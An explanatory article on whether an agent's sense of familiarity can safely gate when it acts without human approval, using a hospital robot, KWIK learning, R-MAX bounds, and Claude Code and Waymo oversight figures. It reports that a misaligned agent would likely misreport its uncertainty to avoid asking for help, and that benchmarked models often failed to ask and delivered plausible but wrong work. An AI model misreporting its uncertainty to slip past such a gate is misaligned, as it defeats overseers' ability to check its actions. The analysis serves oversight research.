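# Can a learned agent's own sense of familiarity safely decide when it acts alone?

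## What it means for familiarity to decide when an agent acts alone

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. Delivery robots, self-driving cars and language models that run commands on a computer are all agents. People who deploy an agent usually don't trust it enough to leave it unchecked, but they don't want to check every action either. A common compromise is to let the agent act alone in situations covered by its past experience and have it hand all other decisions to a person.

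The compromise needs a familiarity signal, a number or verdict on how well past experience covers the present situation. It also needs an autonomy gate, a rule that uses this signal to decide whether the agent acts alone. If f(s, a) is the signal for action a in situation s, and τ is a threshold, the agent acts alone when f(s, a) ≥ τ and otherwise hands the decision over. The rule is trivial, so all the difficulty is in f and in what a high value of f establishes.

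### A robot with 200 choices

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines between wards. The corridors have 50 junctions, and the robot can make 4 moves at each, which gives 200 junction-move pairs. One of these pairs takes the robot down stairs it cannot climb back up, and nobody has told the robot which one.

Researchers usually model a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, a number of steps to plan over, and a transition function, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the robot, the states are the 50 junctions plus the stairwell, the actions are the 4 moves, and the reward might be 1 at the ward waiting for a delivery. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend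 only on the current state and action. If a low battery makes the robot stall on ramps, the battery level has to be part of the state, and with ten battery levels the 50 junctions become 500 states. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The robot has to learn a good policy without knowing the transition probabilities at the start.

Trying the stairwell is an irreversible error, one that no later good conduct can make up for. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes every error is recoverable. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try everything and make up for its losses afterwards. But a robot that tries all 200 pairs will at some point try the stairwell, and after that it can't make any more deliveries.

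The robot can avoid the fall by asking a mentor, a person or trusted policy that shows or chooses the action when asked. Here the mentor is a porter with a phone, who knows about the stairwell, so the robot can learn about it without falling in. It therefore matters whether the robot has only visited a situation or has vetted experience of it, meaning that a mentor has shown or checked the right action there. The robot should never try the stairwell move, and one call to the porter is enough for it to learn this.

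### Why not watch it all the time?

The porter could instead approve every move. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent, used to have a similar default, asking users to approve actions one at a time. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also had a research vendor slip one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests of each of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so people with something to lose may well do better than 13.6%. The drop from 17% to 5% is more worrying, because a porter would be approving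 moves all day.

People also supervise a smaller share of an agent's steps as tasks get longer. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic says this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The computer scientist Benjamin Plaut argues that better training cannot, in general, make supervision unnecessary. The situations an agent meets in use differ from those it saw in training, a difference called distribution shift. A designer can shrink the difference by training on more kinds of situation, but the world keeps changing, and some situations did not exist when training ended. Plaut also argues that an agent cannot learn to generalize correctly to all of them. His example, in *AI Safety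 via Generalization and Caution*, is a robot that has learned to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients. In use, the surface also holds a vase. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data is compatible with all three, so even a better learning algorithm could not determine which is true from that data.

A robot can resolve some, but not all, of the ambiguity in Plaut's vase example by looking around the room. Shah and colleagues observed that people have usually been living in a room before a robot arrives, so an intact vase is evidence that they want it intact. Their algorithm inferred what the occupant of a simulated room cared about from the state of the room, and it steered the robot around a vase that nobody had mentioned. It failed in a room where the vase stood far from any path the occupant would have taken. That vase would have stayed intact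 whether or not the occupant cared about it, so its condition was no evidence of what they wanted, and the robot broke it. The hospital robot has the same trouble with a tray on the corridor floor, which could be rubbish or a sterile kit that a nurse put down for a minute.

When the data cannot settle a question, the agent needs to notice that the question is open so that someone can settle it. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this with a fable about a classifier meant to detect tanks. Every photograph with a tank happened to be taken on a sunny day, so the classifier learned to detect sunshine. A person looking at the same photographs might have asked whether the goal was to detect tanks or sunshine. But asking questions is not enough, because a system that had already settled on brightness could ask only about pictures of medium brightness, and tanks would never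 come up.

Plaut proposes agent-requested supervision, in which an agent that recognizes it is uncertain or in unfamiliar territory asks for help and does something cautious (possibly nothing) until help comes. Robotaxis already use a version of this. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff answer requests from the cars but do not watch them continuously. The car may use or reject the advice, which makes this a weaker handover than the porter's. About 70 people were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

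### Who computes the signal

For the robot with 200 pairs, the simplest signal is counted familiarity, which is how often a state and action have occurred together before. A few lines of code compute it by keeping a table of 200 entries, all starting at 0, and adding 1 to an entry each time the robot makes that move at that junction. If the threshold is 5 and the porter approves every harmless move, the 199 harmless pairs lead to at most 995 phone calls in total, however many years the robot runs. After that, only the stairwell move still triggers a call.

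If the robot's state is a camera picture, nearly every count is 0 because pictures almost never repeat exactly, so the robot phones the porter nearly every time. Plaut and his co-authors note that an agent in the real world will likely never see exactly the same state twice, so they replace the count with a measure of how similar the present state is to earlier ones. Estimated familiarity is familiarity that a trained model computes, rather than a count of exact repeats. *When to ASK* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards. The gate uses a measure of the agent's uncertainty to decide when the agent gets help from a language model in unfamiliar states.

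Reported familiarity is what the agent says about its own knowledge or chance of success. Claude Code reports it informally when it stops to ask the user a question. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which Anthropic took as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic added that the agent may stop at the wrong moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The same model that chooses the agent's actions also produces this signal.

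### What a high reading leaves open

Familiarity is easy to confuse with more desirable properties, such as competence. The robot may have crossed a junction 300 times and taken the long route every time because nobody showed it the shorter one. Its count would be high even though its policy is poor. It might also do well in a new wing with the same layout as the old one, where its count is zero.

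Confidence is also different from familiarity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of how machine-learning systems cause accidents, describes a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings that does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors. Conversely, the robot can be familiar with a situation but unsure what will happen, as when it waits at two lifts that are equally likely to come first. After a thousand visits it is as familiar with the lifts as it could be, and it should still give the left one only a 50% chance of coming first.

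Familiar situations can still be dangerous. The robot could destroy itself by slipping in the corridor along the top of the stairs, even if it has used that corridor every day for a year, while a linen cupboard it has never entered poses little danger to anyone. Some gates are based on stakes instead of familiarity. The automatic check that now replaces most approvals in Claude Code targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Such actions are uncommon, and only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. A sensible designer would probably use both kinds of gate, since a check on stakes doesn't help when nobody has recognized an action's stakes.

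### The gate's two errors

A gate can let the agent act where it should have asked. This happens under false familiarity, when the signal marks a situation as familiar but the agent is not competent in it. For example, a fire door near the pharmacy might close at night, while the robot's state records the junction but not the hour. The robot's daytime visits give the junction a high count, so at two in the morning the gate lets it proceed and it drives into the door.

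*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that language-model agents needed and tested whether they noticed. With complete information, the leading models passed 75–89% of the tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask, they passed 4–24%. Most of them failed by never asking, forming wrong beliefs and delivering plausible work. Missing information is not quite the same as an unfamiliar situation, but in both cases the error is to act alone when the agent should ask. The high scores with complete information make it hard to blame the failures on a lack of skill at the tasks.

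The opposite error is needless asking, in which the agent hands over a decision it would have got right. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that these requests spiked and led to a backlog, then to delays that added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem did not seem to be a failure of the cars' software but of how Waymo managed its operations. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about outages so that they would proceed more decisively, which suggests that the company thought many of the requests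 were needless.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Raising τ makes the robot hit fewer doors but make more calls. How well this works depends on how well f ranks the situations. If f is high at the fire door and low in the linen cupboard, no value of τ will prevent both errors. Needless calls can also make the robot less safe. If porters behave like the testers whose detection rate for dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5%, each needless call makes them slightly more likely to approve a dangerous action in the stairwell.

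### The case for the gate, in five premises

The claim that such a gate is both safe and useful rests on five premises.

1. The signal reads "familiar" only where the agent predicts accurately.
2. Accurate prediction there makes acting alone safe.
3. Requests for help become rare enough for the agent to be useful.
4. All this still holds when a trained model estimates the signal or the agent states it.
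5. The agent does not distort the signal.

The premise about accurate prediction looks achievable with the table of 200 counts and an honest porter. For some problems, it can be proved for KWIK ("knows what it knows") learners, which must be accurate whenever they answer and may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed KWIK learning under the problem of identifying ambiguities like the one about the tanks.

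Accurate prediction does not by itself make it safe for an agent to act alone. A coffee robot could predict with perfect accuracy that its arm will break the vase and still have no information about whether anyone minds. Counts of where its moves lead describe transitions, and they reflect what people want only if a mentor's verdicts went into them. The premise that accurate prediction implies safety is therefore better supported for a gate built on vetted experience than for one built on visit counts.

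Whether requests become rare depends on the world as well as on the agent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, though they also found conditions under which it can avoid both. Requests that are rare on average can still arrive all at once, as they did in San Francisco when one cause made many cars unsure on the same evening. Outsiders have little information about how often requests occur. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), US senator Ed Markey said that none of the seven self-driving companies he questioned disclosed how often remote staff step in.

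Most agents that people now want to deploy have no table of counts, so the case for them depends on the premise about estimated and reported signals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 that a safety check that depends on a trained system may fail silently when the data differ enough from the system's training data. An autonomy gate that uses an estimated signal is such a check, so it may fail silently on the unfamiliar data it is meant to catch.

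The remaining problem is distortion. Plaut grants that a misaligned agent, one that in effect pursues something other than what its designers intended, would likely misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends the method as part of training, not as a monitor for catching such agents after deployment. The training should leave the agent uncertain about its own objective and so give it a reason to ask. This may be the right place to work on the problem, but the gate then depends on that training having succeeded. If training fails, the agent has no such reason to ask, and the gate cannot distinguish its reports of familiarity from an honest agent's.

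## KWIK learning: predicting only when the answer is known

The gate's first premise is that the signal reads "familiar" only where the agent predicts accurately. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced KWIK learners, which meet this condition by definition, and worked out which problems they can solve without constantly asking for help.

### The protocol

A KWIK learner receives a stream of inputs and owes an output for each. For the hospital robot, an input might be a junction and a move, and the output might be the probability that the move succeeds. The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, which is a set of candidate rules for getting from inputs to outputs. It also starts with two numbers: ε is the largest error it may make in an answer, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that it ever exceeds that error. A run then goes like this:

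1. The environment picks the true rule from H and keeps it hidden.
2. The environment picks an input, which may be the most awkward one it can find.
3. The learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know".
4. If the learner answers, the answer must be within ε of the true value. A single worse answer makes the whole run a failure.
5. If the learner says "I don't know", it observes the true value, or a noisy version of it, such as one flip of a coin whose bias is the true value. Then the environment picks the next input.

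The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of don't-knows must also stay below a bound B(ε, δ) however long the run lasts, since otherwise a learner could succeed by never answering. So the definition covers the accuracy premise and part of the premise that requests become rare. It relies on realizability, the assumption in step 1 that the truth is in H. Without that assumption, the answers may be inaccurate.

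### Why the input distribution doesn't matter

Two older frameworks give weaker guarantees than KWIK. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner studies labelled examples and must then do well on new inputs from the same fixed distribution. In mistake-bound learning, an adversary picks the inputs and the learner must answer every one. The total number of mistakes is limited, but the last one can come arbitrarily late. KWIK combines PAC's ban on mistakes after training with the adversarial inputs of mistake-bound learning.

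This combination suits an agent that chooses where it goes. Suppose the hospital robot discovers a shortcut through the east wing and starts using it. Its own learning now takes it to junctions it rarely saw before, so a PAC guarantee for the old mix of junctions no longer applies. A KWIK guarantee holds for every sequence of inputs, including any that the robot's own choices produce. A mistake-bound guarantee also holds for every sequence, but it allows a few errors, and the first could send the robot into the stairwell.

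### Known and unknown costs on a map

Li and colleagues introduce the idea with an agent that travels repeatedly from a start to a goal and can take any of three routes. Each stretch of road has three known features, written as a vector such as [1, 1, 1], and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights are [1, 2, 0], but the agent doesn't know them. The top route therefore costs 12, the middle one 13 and the bottom one 14.

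The agent first takes the middle route because it has the fewest stretches. There it observes a cost of 3 for [1, 1, 1] four times and a cost of 1 for [1, 0, 0] once. Ordinary regression could reasonably settle on the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit these observations exactly. With those weights, the predicted cost of each of the other two routes is 14, compared with 13 for the middle route. The agent therefore keeps taking the middle route and never learns that the top route is cheaper.

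A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from the data. The agent has never travelled the [0, 1, 1] stretch of the bottom route, but [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore predict that the bottom route costs 14. The top route includes [0, 0, 1], which no combination of the two observed vectors can produce, so its cost could be anything and the learner outputs "I don't know". Once it has observed that cost, it can solve for all three weights. With d features, it needs at most d such observations, since each one adds a dimension to the space spanned by the observed vectors.

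The learner has never visited the stretch [0, 1, 1] but can still predict its cost exactly. Its ability to predict the cost is a better signal than a visit count, which would have sent the agent to the porter.

How the agent responds to a don't-know is a separate choice. In this example, it provisionally assumes that the unknown stretch is free, so it takes the top route to find out. KWIK grew out of exploration algorithms such as R-MAX, which steer an agent towards what it hasn't learned yet. An autonomy gate instead uses a don't-know to make the agent stop. KWIK's definition doesn't specify who supplies the observation in step 5, but in a hospital with a stairwell it should be the porter.

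### Who starts the fights?

The simplest KWIK algorithm memorizes answers. It outputs "I don't know" the first time it receives an input, stores the answer, and repeats that answer whenever the input recurs. If the answers are free of noise, it outputs "I don't know" at most once per possible input, which is at most 200 times for the robot. The algorithm is a count-based gate with a threshold of 1.

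The enumeration algorithm can do much better. It keeps a list of all the hypotheses that fit the data so far. If they all agree on the current input, it outputs their shared answer. If any two disagree, it outputs "I don't know", observes the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that was wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so with a class of |H| hypotheses the algorithm gives that output at most |H| − 1 times.

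Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who either person is. With 10 patrons, there are 10 × 9 = 90 hypotheses about who the two are, so enumeration returns "I don't know" at most 89 times. Memorization may need an example of each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible groups of patrons.

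Suppose the first group consists of Ann, Bob and Cal. Of the 90 hypotheses, 21 predict a fight (3 possible instigators in the bar, times 7 possible peacemakers outside it) and 69 predict a quiet night, so the algorithm says "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which means the instigator must be Ann, Bob or Cal. This one observation lets the algorithm predict a quiet night for all 128 groups drawn only from the other seven patrons, most of which may never have met. The algorithm could have predicted a quiet night for a full bar before the first observation, because the peacemaker would be there.

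A learner that must never be wrong can answer only when all surviving hypotheses agree. If two disagree, either could be true, so either answer could be wrong. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015), a survey of this field, presents a proof of the same point for learners that train on random examples.

However, the hypotheses in H can all agree and still be wrong if H leaves out the true rule. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the input 2 gives 2 and the input 8 gives 4. If H contains only straight lines, the learner predicts 5/3 for the input 1. If H contains only distances from an unknown point, it predicts 3 with equal certainty, because the point must be 4. If H contains both kinds of rule, the predictions disagree and the learner outputs "I don't know".

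### A coin, and 200 coins

When outcomes are noisy, a learner needs more observations before it can predict accurately. Suppose it must estimate the unknown probability p that a coin lands heads. Any estimate it gives must be within ε of p, and it sees one flip each time it answers "I don't know."

The natural method is to say "I don't know" T times and then answer with the share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the probability that this share is off by more than ε at no more than 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for T gives

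T = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is about 185 flips. Because ε is squared, an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 18,400.

The robot can combine learners by treating each of its 200 junction-move pairs as a coin that shows whether the move works, and running one coin learner for each pair. Limiting each learner's probability of failure to δ/200 keeps the probability that any of them fails to at most δ. Each coin then needs 450 observations, for a total of up to 90,000, compared with 200 when there is no noise.

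Those numbers apply if the robot learns from individual outcomes. Li and colleagues point out that a learner that could observe p directly would need only one don't-know. A porter who says "that lift comes first about half the time" replaces 185 waits at the lift, and if a porter says "those are stairs", the robot never has to find out by trying them. How often a gated agent must say "I don't know" therefore depends heavily on what the mentor can tell it.

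Noise also raises the bound on don't-knows for the weighted sums on the map, from d to a number that grows roughly as d³/ε⁴. The algorithm that achieves this bound estimates its certainty partly from how many earlier samples it has and how close they are to the present input, which makes it an early example of estimated familiarity backed by a proof.

### What certainty costs

Suppose the robot's designers know only that exactly one of the 200 junction-move pairs leads down the stairs. H then contains 200 hypotheses, one for each pair. A mistake-bound learner can predict "harmless" until it is wrong once, which identifies the bad pair, and it will never be wrong again. That is an excellent result in the mistake-bound framework, but the one mistake sends the robot down the stairs. A KWIK learner has to ask about every new pair until it finds the bad one or has only one left, which can take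 199 questions.

A hospital could tolerate that many questions. But *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses the same kind of problem to show how quickly the number grows. If n yes-or-no features describe the input and exactly one combination is special, the KWIK learner may need 2^n − 1 don't-knows. With 30 features, that is more than a billion, while the guessing learner still makes only one mistake.

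Rules that require several conditions at once, called conjunctions, have the same problem. An example is "the robot may enter if the light is green and the door is open and no patient is inside". With n features, a learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Its first wrong "no" reveals a case where entry was fine, which rules out every condition that the case didn't meet. Each later mistake rules out at least one more. Li and colleagues state that a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times for the same class. For 40 features, that is about a million don't-knows, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the learner that guesses.

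These are worst cases, in which an adversary chooses the order of the inputs. Inputs in a hospital are not usually adversarial, and a real robot might need to ask far fewer questions. But a learner can abstain too often even without an adversary. Balsubramani describes a construction by El-Yaniv and Wiener in which random data lie on two separate arcs, with all positive examples on one and all negative examples on the other. H is the set of straight lines, and many of them separate the arcs perfectly, but a line can always cut off a single new point from the rest of its arc and still classify every point already seen correctly. So for practically every new point, some hypotheses that fit the data disagree, and a learner that predicts only when they all agree abstains with probability 1, no matter how much data it has.

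### Trading mistakes for questions

Sayedi and colleagues asked how much it helps to allow the learner a few mistakes. In their version, the learner finds out the right answer after every round, whether or not it answered. If it may make one mistake, it should count how many surviving hypotheses disagree with the majority on each input. If fewer than √|H| disagree, it should answer with the majority. Otherwise it should say "I don't know".

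Each don't-know then removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there can be at most √|H| of them before the first mistake. A mistake means the minority was right, which leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses. Plain enumeration needs at most √|H| more don't-knows to find the right one, for a total of at most 2√|H|. The bar owner who can tolerate one unexpected fight needs at most 18 don't-knows instead of 89.

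With k mistakes allowed, the bound becomes (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a class of a million hypotheses the figures are as follows.

| Mistakes allowed | Don't-knows needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The last row is simple majority voting, where every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

Allowing the first mistake reduces the number of "I don't know" answers far more than allowing any later one. This helps an agent whose errors do little harm, like a robot that sometimes takes the long corridor. It doesn't help with the stairwell, because the bounds count mistakes without regard to how bad they are. A designer would want to sort the decisions first and allow mistakes only where the agent can recover, which again requires someone to recognize the stakes.

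Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, defined a measure that, for any class, equals the smallest worst-case total of mistakes and abstentions that a deterministic learner can achieve with a budget of k mistakes. KWIK with yes-or-no answers is the case k = 0. Li and colleagues had left finding such a measure as an open problem.

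For some very simple classes, the learner may have to ask infinitely many questions. Suppose the robot has to predict whether it can carry a load up a ramp, and the most it can carry is somewhere between 0 and 40 kg. An adversary offers 20 kg, and the robot asks and learns that this is fine. The adversary then offers 30 kg, which is too much, then 25 kg, and so on. Each load falls in the middle of the remaining gap, so the robot always has to ask, even after a dozen questions have narrowed the gap to about 10 grams.

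Learners also differ in what they see after abstaining. A KWIK learner always sees the answer, like a robot that phones the porter. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies learners that receive a fixed penalty for abstaining and don't see the right answer afterward, like a robot that just stops. The paper's algorithm has an average penalty per round that approaches that of the best available pairing of a predictor with an abstention rule. This guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't rule out a disastrous error.

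### Ordinary days with strange inputs mixed in

Nobody chooses a hospital robot's loads to defeat it, but some of its inputs may still be very strange. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel et al., 2023) proposed a model between purely random and purely adversarial inputs. On some rounds the input comes from a fixed "clean" distribution. On the others an adversary inserts whatever it likes, as often as it likes, and the learner never finds out which rounds were which. Mistakes count against the learner on every round, but abstentions count only on clean rounds. An autonomy gate scored this way is penalized for asking needlessly about ordinary inputs, but not for asking about strange ones.

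How well this works depends on whether the learner knows what ordinary inputs look like. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a learner that knows the clean distribution. Its bounds depend on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class's hypotheses can label in every possible way. The ramp has VC dimension 1. Over a million rounds with such a class, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes, and on average it abstains needlessly no more than twice.

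Without that knowledge, the error bounds are much worse. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) proves a lower bound for a certain class of VC dimension 1. For any learner, any number of rounds T and any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces either T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions on average. Blanchard and colleagues later matched this bound up to constant factors for adversaries that fix their insertions in advance. A learner that balances the two errors over a million rounds should expect on the order of a thousand of each.

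For the stairwell, the relevant case is α = 0, where a learner that keeps its expected number of mistakes below 1/32 must abstain needlessly on at least half of all rounds. This is similar to Plaut, Zhu and Russell's choice between constant asking and near-certain catastrophe. The bound concerns one awkward class and a hostile adversary, so it doesn't show that a hospital robot would do this badly. But a designer who wants almost no mistakes and few calls for help has to assume something more about the robot's world. A long log of ordinary days would be a reasonable start, since it approximates the clean distribution.

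### The proposal to use it for alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, took up KWIK learning early. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* starts with a powerful but not especially reliable system that predicts how people would answer yes-or-no questions. The article aims to use the system's predictions where they are reliable and ask a person everywhere else. It argues that the usual guarantees are too weak for this, because one wrong prediction could be catastrophic and the system won't always be given questions like those it was trained on.

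Arbital's example has 100 experts, at least one of which predicts well. For each question, the learner collects a probability from every expert that has done well so far. If these probabilities all lie within ε of each other, it outputs one of them. If they don't, it asks the person and uses the answer to update the experts' standing. Over time, every expert either predicts well or loses influence.

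With exact answers, enumeration would need at most 99 questions. But a single "yes" can't refute an expert who said 70%, so the learner has to add up each expert's errors over many disagreements. Li and colleagues' upper bound for this method is about 3,300 questions to separate two experts when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A person could answer that many, but probably not for every pair in a large collection of experts.

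Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, were drawn to KWIK because it can guarantee that a system eventually makes no significant mistakes. Conformal prediction produces sets of answers that contain the truth about 95% of the time, which they found insufficient where even one error could do great harm. They also applied KWIK to a version of the tank fable in which all the Soviet tanks appear in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. If H contains both "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness", the two hypotheses disagree about a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner asks. It would not ask if nobody had put the hypothesis about tank type into H.

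According to Arbital, the obstacle is proving that a rich hypothesis class is KWIK-learnable at all. Such proofs are hard to find beyond short lists of experts and linear predictors, a limit also described in MIRI's talk on machine learning and AI risk. A modern neural network represents a vastly larger class than either, and Taylor and colleagues thought that extending KWIK to such networks would very likely require different statistical assumptions.

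Researchers have since proved results for richer classes by changing the assumptions. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) uses the model in which strange inputs are mixed with ordinary ones, and its guarantees cover simple neural networks whose units are either on or off. The guarantees hold even when no hypothesis in the class fits all the labels, but they allow the learner some mistakes. If some hypothesis does fit all the labels, the expected number of mistakes can keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Otherwise, that limit covers only the mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best hypothesis. The algorithm also keeps a separate weight for every member of a family of approximate hypotheses, which would be far too large to store for a network of practical size. A KWIK learner's answers are safe to act on because, except with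 probability δ, none of them is wrong, and nobody has a practical way to give a large neural network that property.

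## Visit counts and PAC-MDP guarantees

A table of 200 junction-move pairs, unlike a large neural network, is small enough for accurate predictions, so it is useful for examining the premise that accurate prediction makes acting alone safe. R-MAX, one of the exploration algorithms that KWIK learning grew out of, learns from such a table. An agent that uses R-MAX provably acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps, but one of those steps can take the hospital robot down the stairs.

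### How R-MAX works

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, described an agent that always follows the best plan according to its current model of the world. The model aims to be accurate about familiar actions and is wildly optimistic about all others. The agent works as follows:

1. For every state-action pair, it keeps a count of its tries, along with the rewards and next states it observed. All counts start at 0.
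2. A pair becomes "known" when its count reaches a threshold m.
3. In the agent's model, known pairs have the rewards and next-state frequencies that the agent observed. Every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward forever.
4. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it.
5. When another pair becomes known, the agent updates the model and plans again.

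To compare plans, the agent has to weigh early rewards against later ones. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k moves from now counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one. If γ = 0.9 and no move earns a reward above 1, the imaginary state has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Suppose the robot already knows a loop that completes one delivery every ten moves. Just after a delivery, staying on the loop is worth about 0.6. According to the model, an untried move five moves away is worth 0.9^5 × 10, or about 5.9, so the robot leaves the loop to try it. Even an untried move 25 moves away is worth about 0.7, which is still more than the loop. The robot will therefore try nearly every move within reach m times before it settles into making deliveries.

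### The PAC-MDP guarantee

The value of a policy π in state s, written V^π(s), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts at s and follows π. V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves there. Let A_t stand for everything the algorithm will do from step t onward, including whatever it does as a result of later learning. Strehl and colleagues count step t as a bad one if

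V^(A_t)(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε,

where s_t is the state the agent is in at that moment. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for any ε and δ, the total number of bad steps in an endless run stays below some polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ. An efficient PAC-MDP algorithm also keeps its memory and its computation per step below such a polynomial.

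For R-MAX, Strehl and colleagues give a bound on bad steps that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

The S²A reflects the size of the model, which needs a probability for each of S next states at each of SA pairs. The robot has 51 states, including the stairwell, and 4 moves. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 10 trillion bad steps, or 330,000 years at one move per second. This is a worst-case figure, and such bounds can be too conservative for the MDPs people meet in practice, according to the paper. The paper also gives a proof of a lower bound that grows as (SA/ε²) ln(S/δ), for learners that meet two simplifying conditions. For the robot, that is about 140,000 bad steps if δ = 0.05, leaving out constant factors. The worst case could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

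### From accurate moves to accurate plans

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the idea of a known state and showed why it is useful for planning. Their simulation lemma shows that any policy earns nearly the same amount in two MDPs with the same states and nearly the same rewards and transition probabilities. The lemma can be applied to the robot by comparing its model with an altered version of the real hospital, in which every unknown pair leads to the imaginary state. The two differ only by the model's estimation errors at known pairs. If those errors are small, the model accurately predicts the value of a plan for as long as the robot stays among known pairs.

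Errors in the estimates for single moves must be much smaller than the error allowed for a whole plan. Suppose the robot estimates that each of 20 moves works 99% of the time, and so expects to complete all 20 moves 82% of the time. If each move really works 89% of the time, every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, but the plan works only 10% of the time. The lemma that Strehl and colleagues use requires the error in each estimate to be no more than the error allowed for the plan multiplied by (1 − γ)/V_max, apart from a constant, where V_max is the largest possible value. V_max is 10 for the robot, so its estimates must be about a hundred times as accurate as its plans.

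The lemma also explains why bad steps are limited in number. If the robot is likely to stay among known pairs for as long as future rewards matter under the discount factor, it will earn about what the model predicts. Because the model overestimates the value of unknown pairs, that prediction is at least roughly the best possible, so the step is a good one. Otherwise, the robot has a real chance of soon reaching an unknown pair and adding to its count, and each pair becomes known after m such visits.

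### The robot tries the stairs

Suppose each move either takes the robot to one fixed place or slips and leaves it where it was. Each pair then has a single unknown slip probability, like the 200 coins in KWIK learning, so m is again about 450 for ε = 0.1, or 90,000 tries in all. An error of 0.1 is too large for long deliveries, as the 20-move plan shows. With ε = 0.01, the error over 20 moves is at most 0.2, but m rises to about 45,000 and the total to 9 million. If a move might lead to any of the 51 states, the robot needs about 8,700 tries per pair even for a combined error of 0.1 over all of them.

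The stairwell move is one of the 200 pairs, and R-MAX treats it like the rest. Many versions break ties by choosing the move the agent has tried least often from its current state. Barring slips, a robot that does this falls by its fourth visit to the junction above the stairs. Strehl and colleagues note that the agent could equally well finish all its tries of one move before starting the next. In that case the robot could last until its 1,351st visit, though the same guarantee covers both versions.

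The stairwell move never becomes known, because its count stops at 1. The robot's four moves at the bottom of the stairs are also unknown, so R-MAX has the robot try each of them 450 times.

### What the guarantee leaves out

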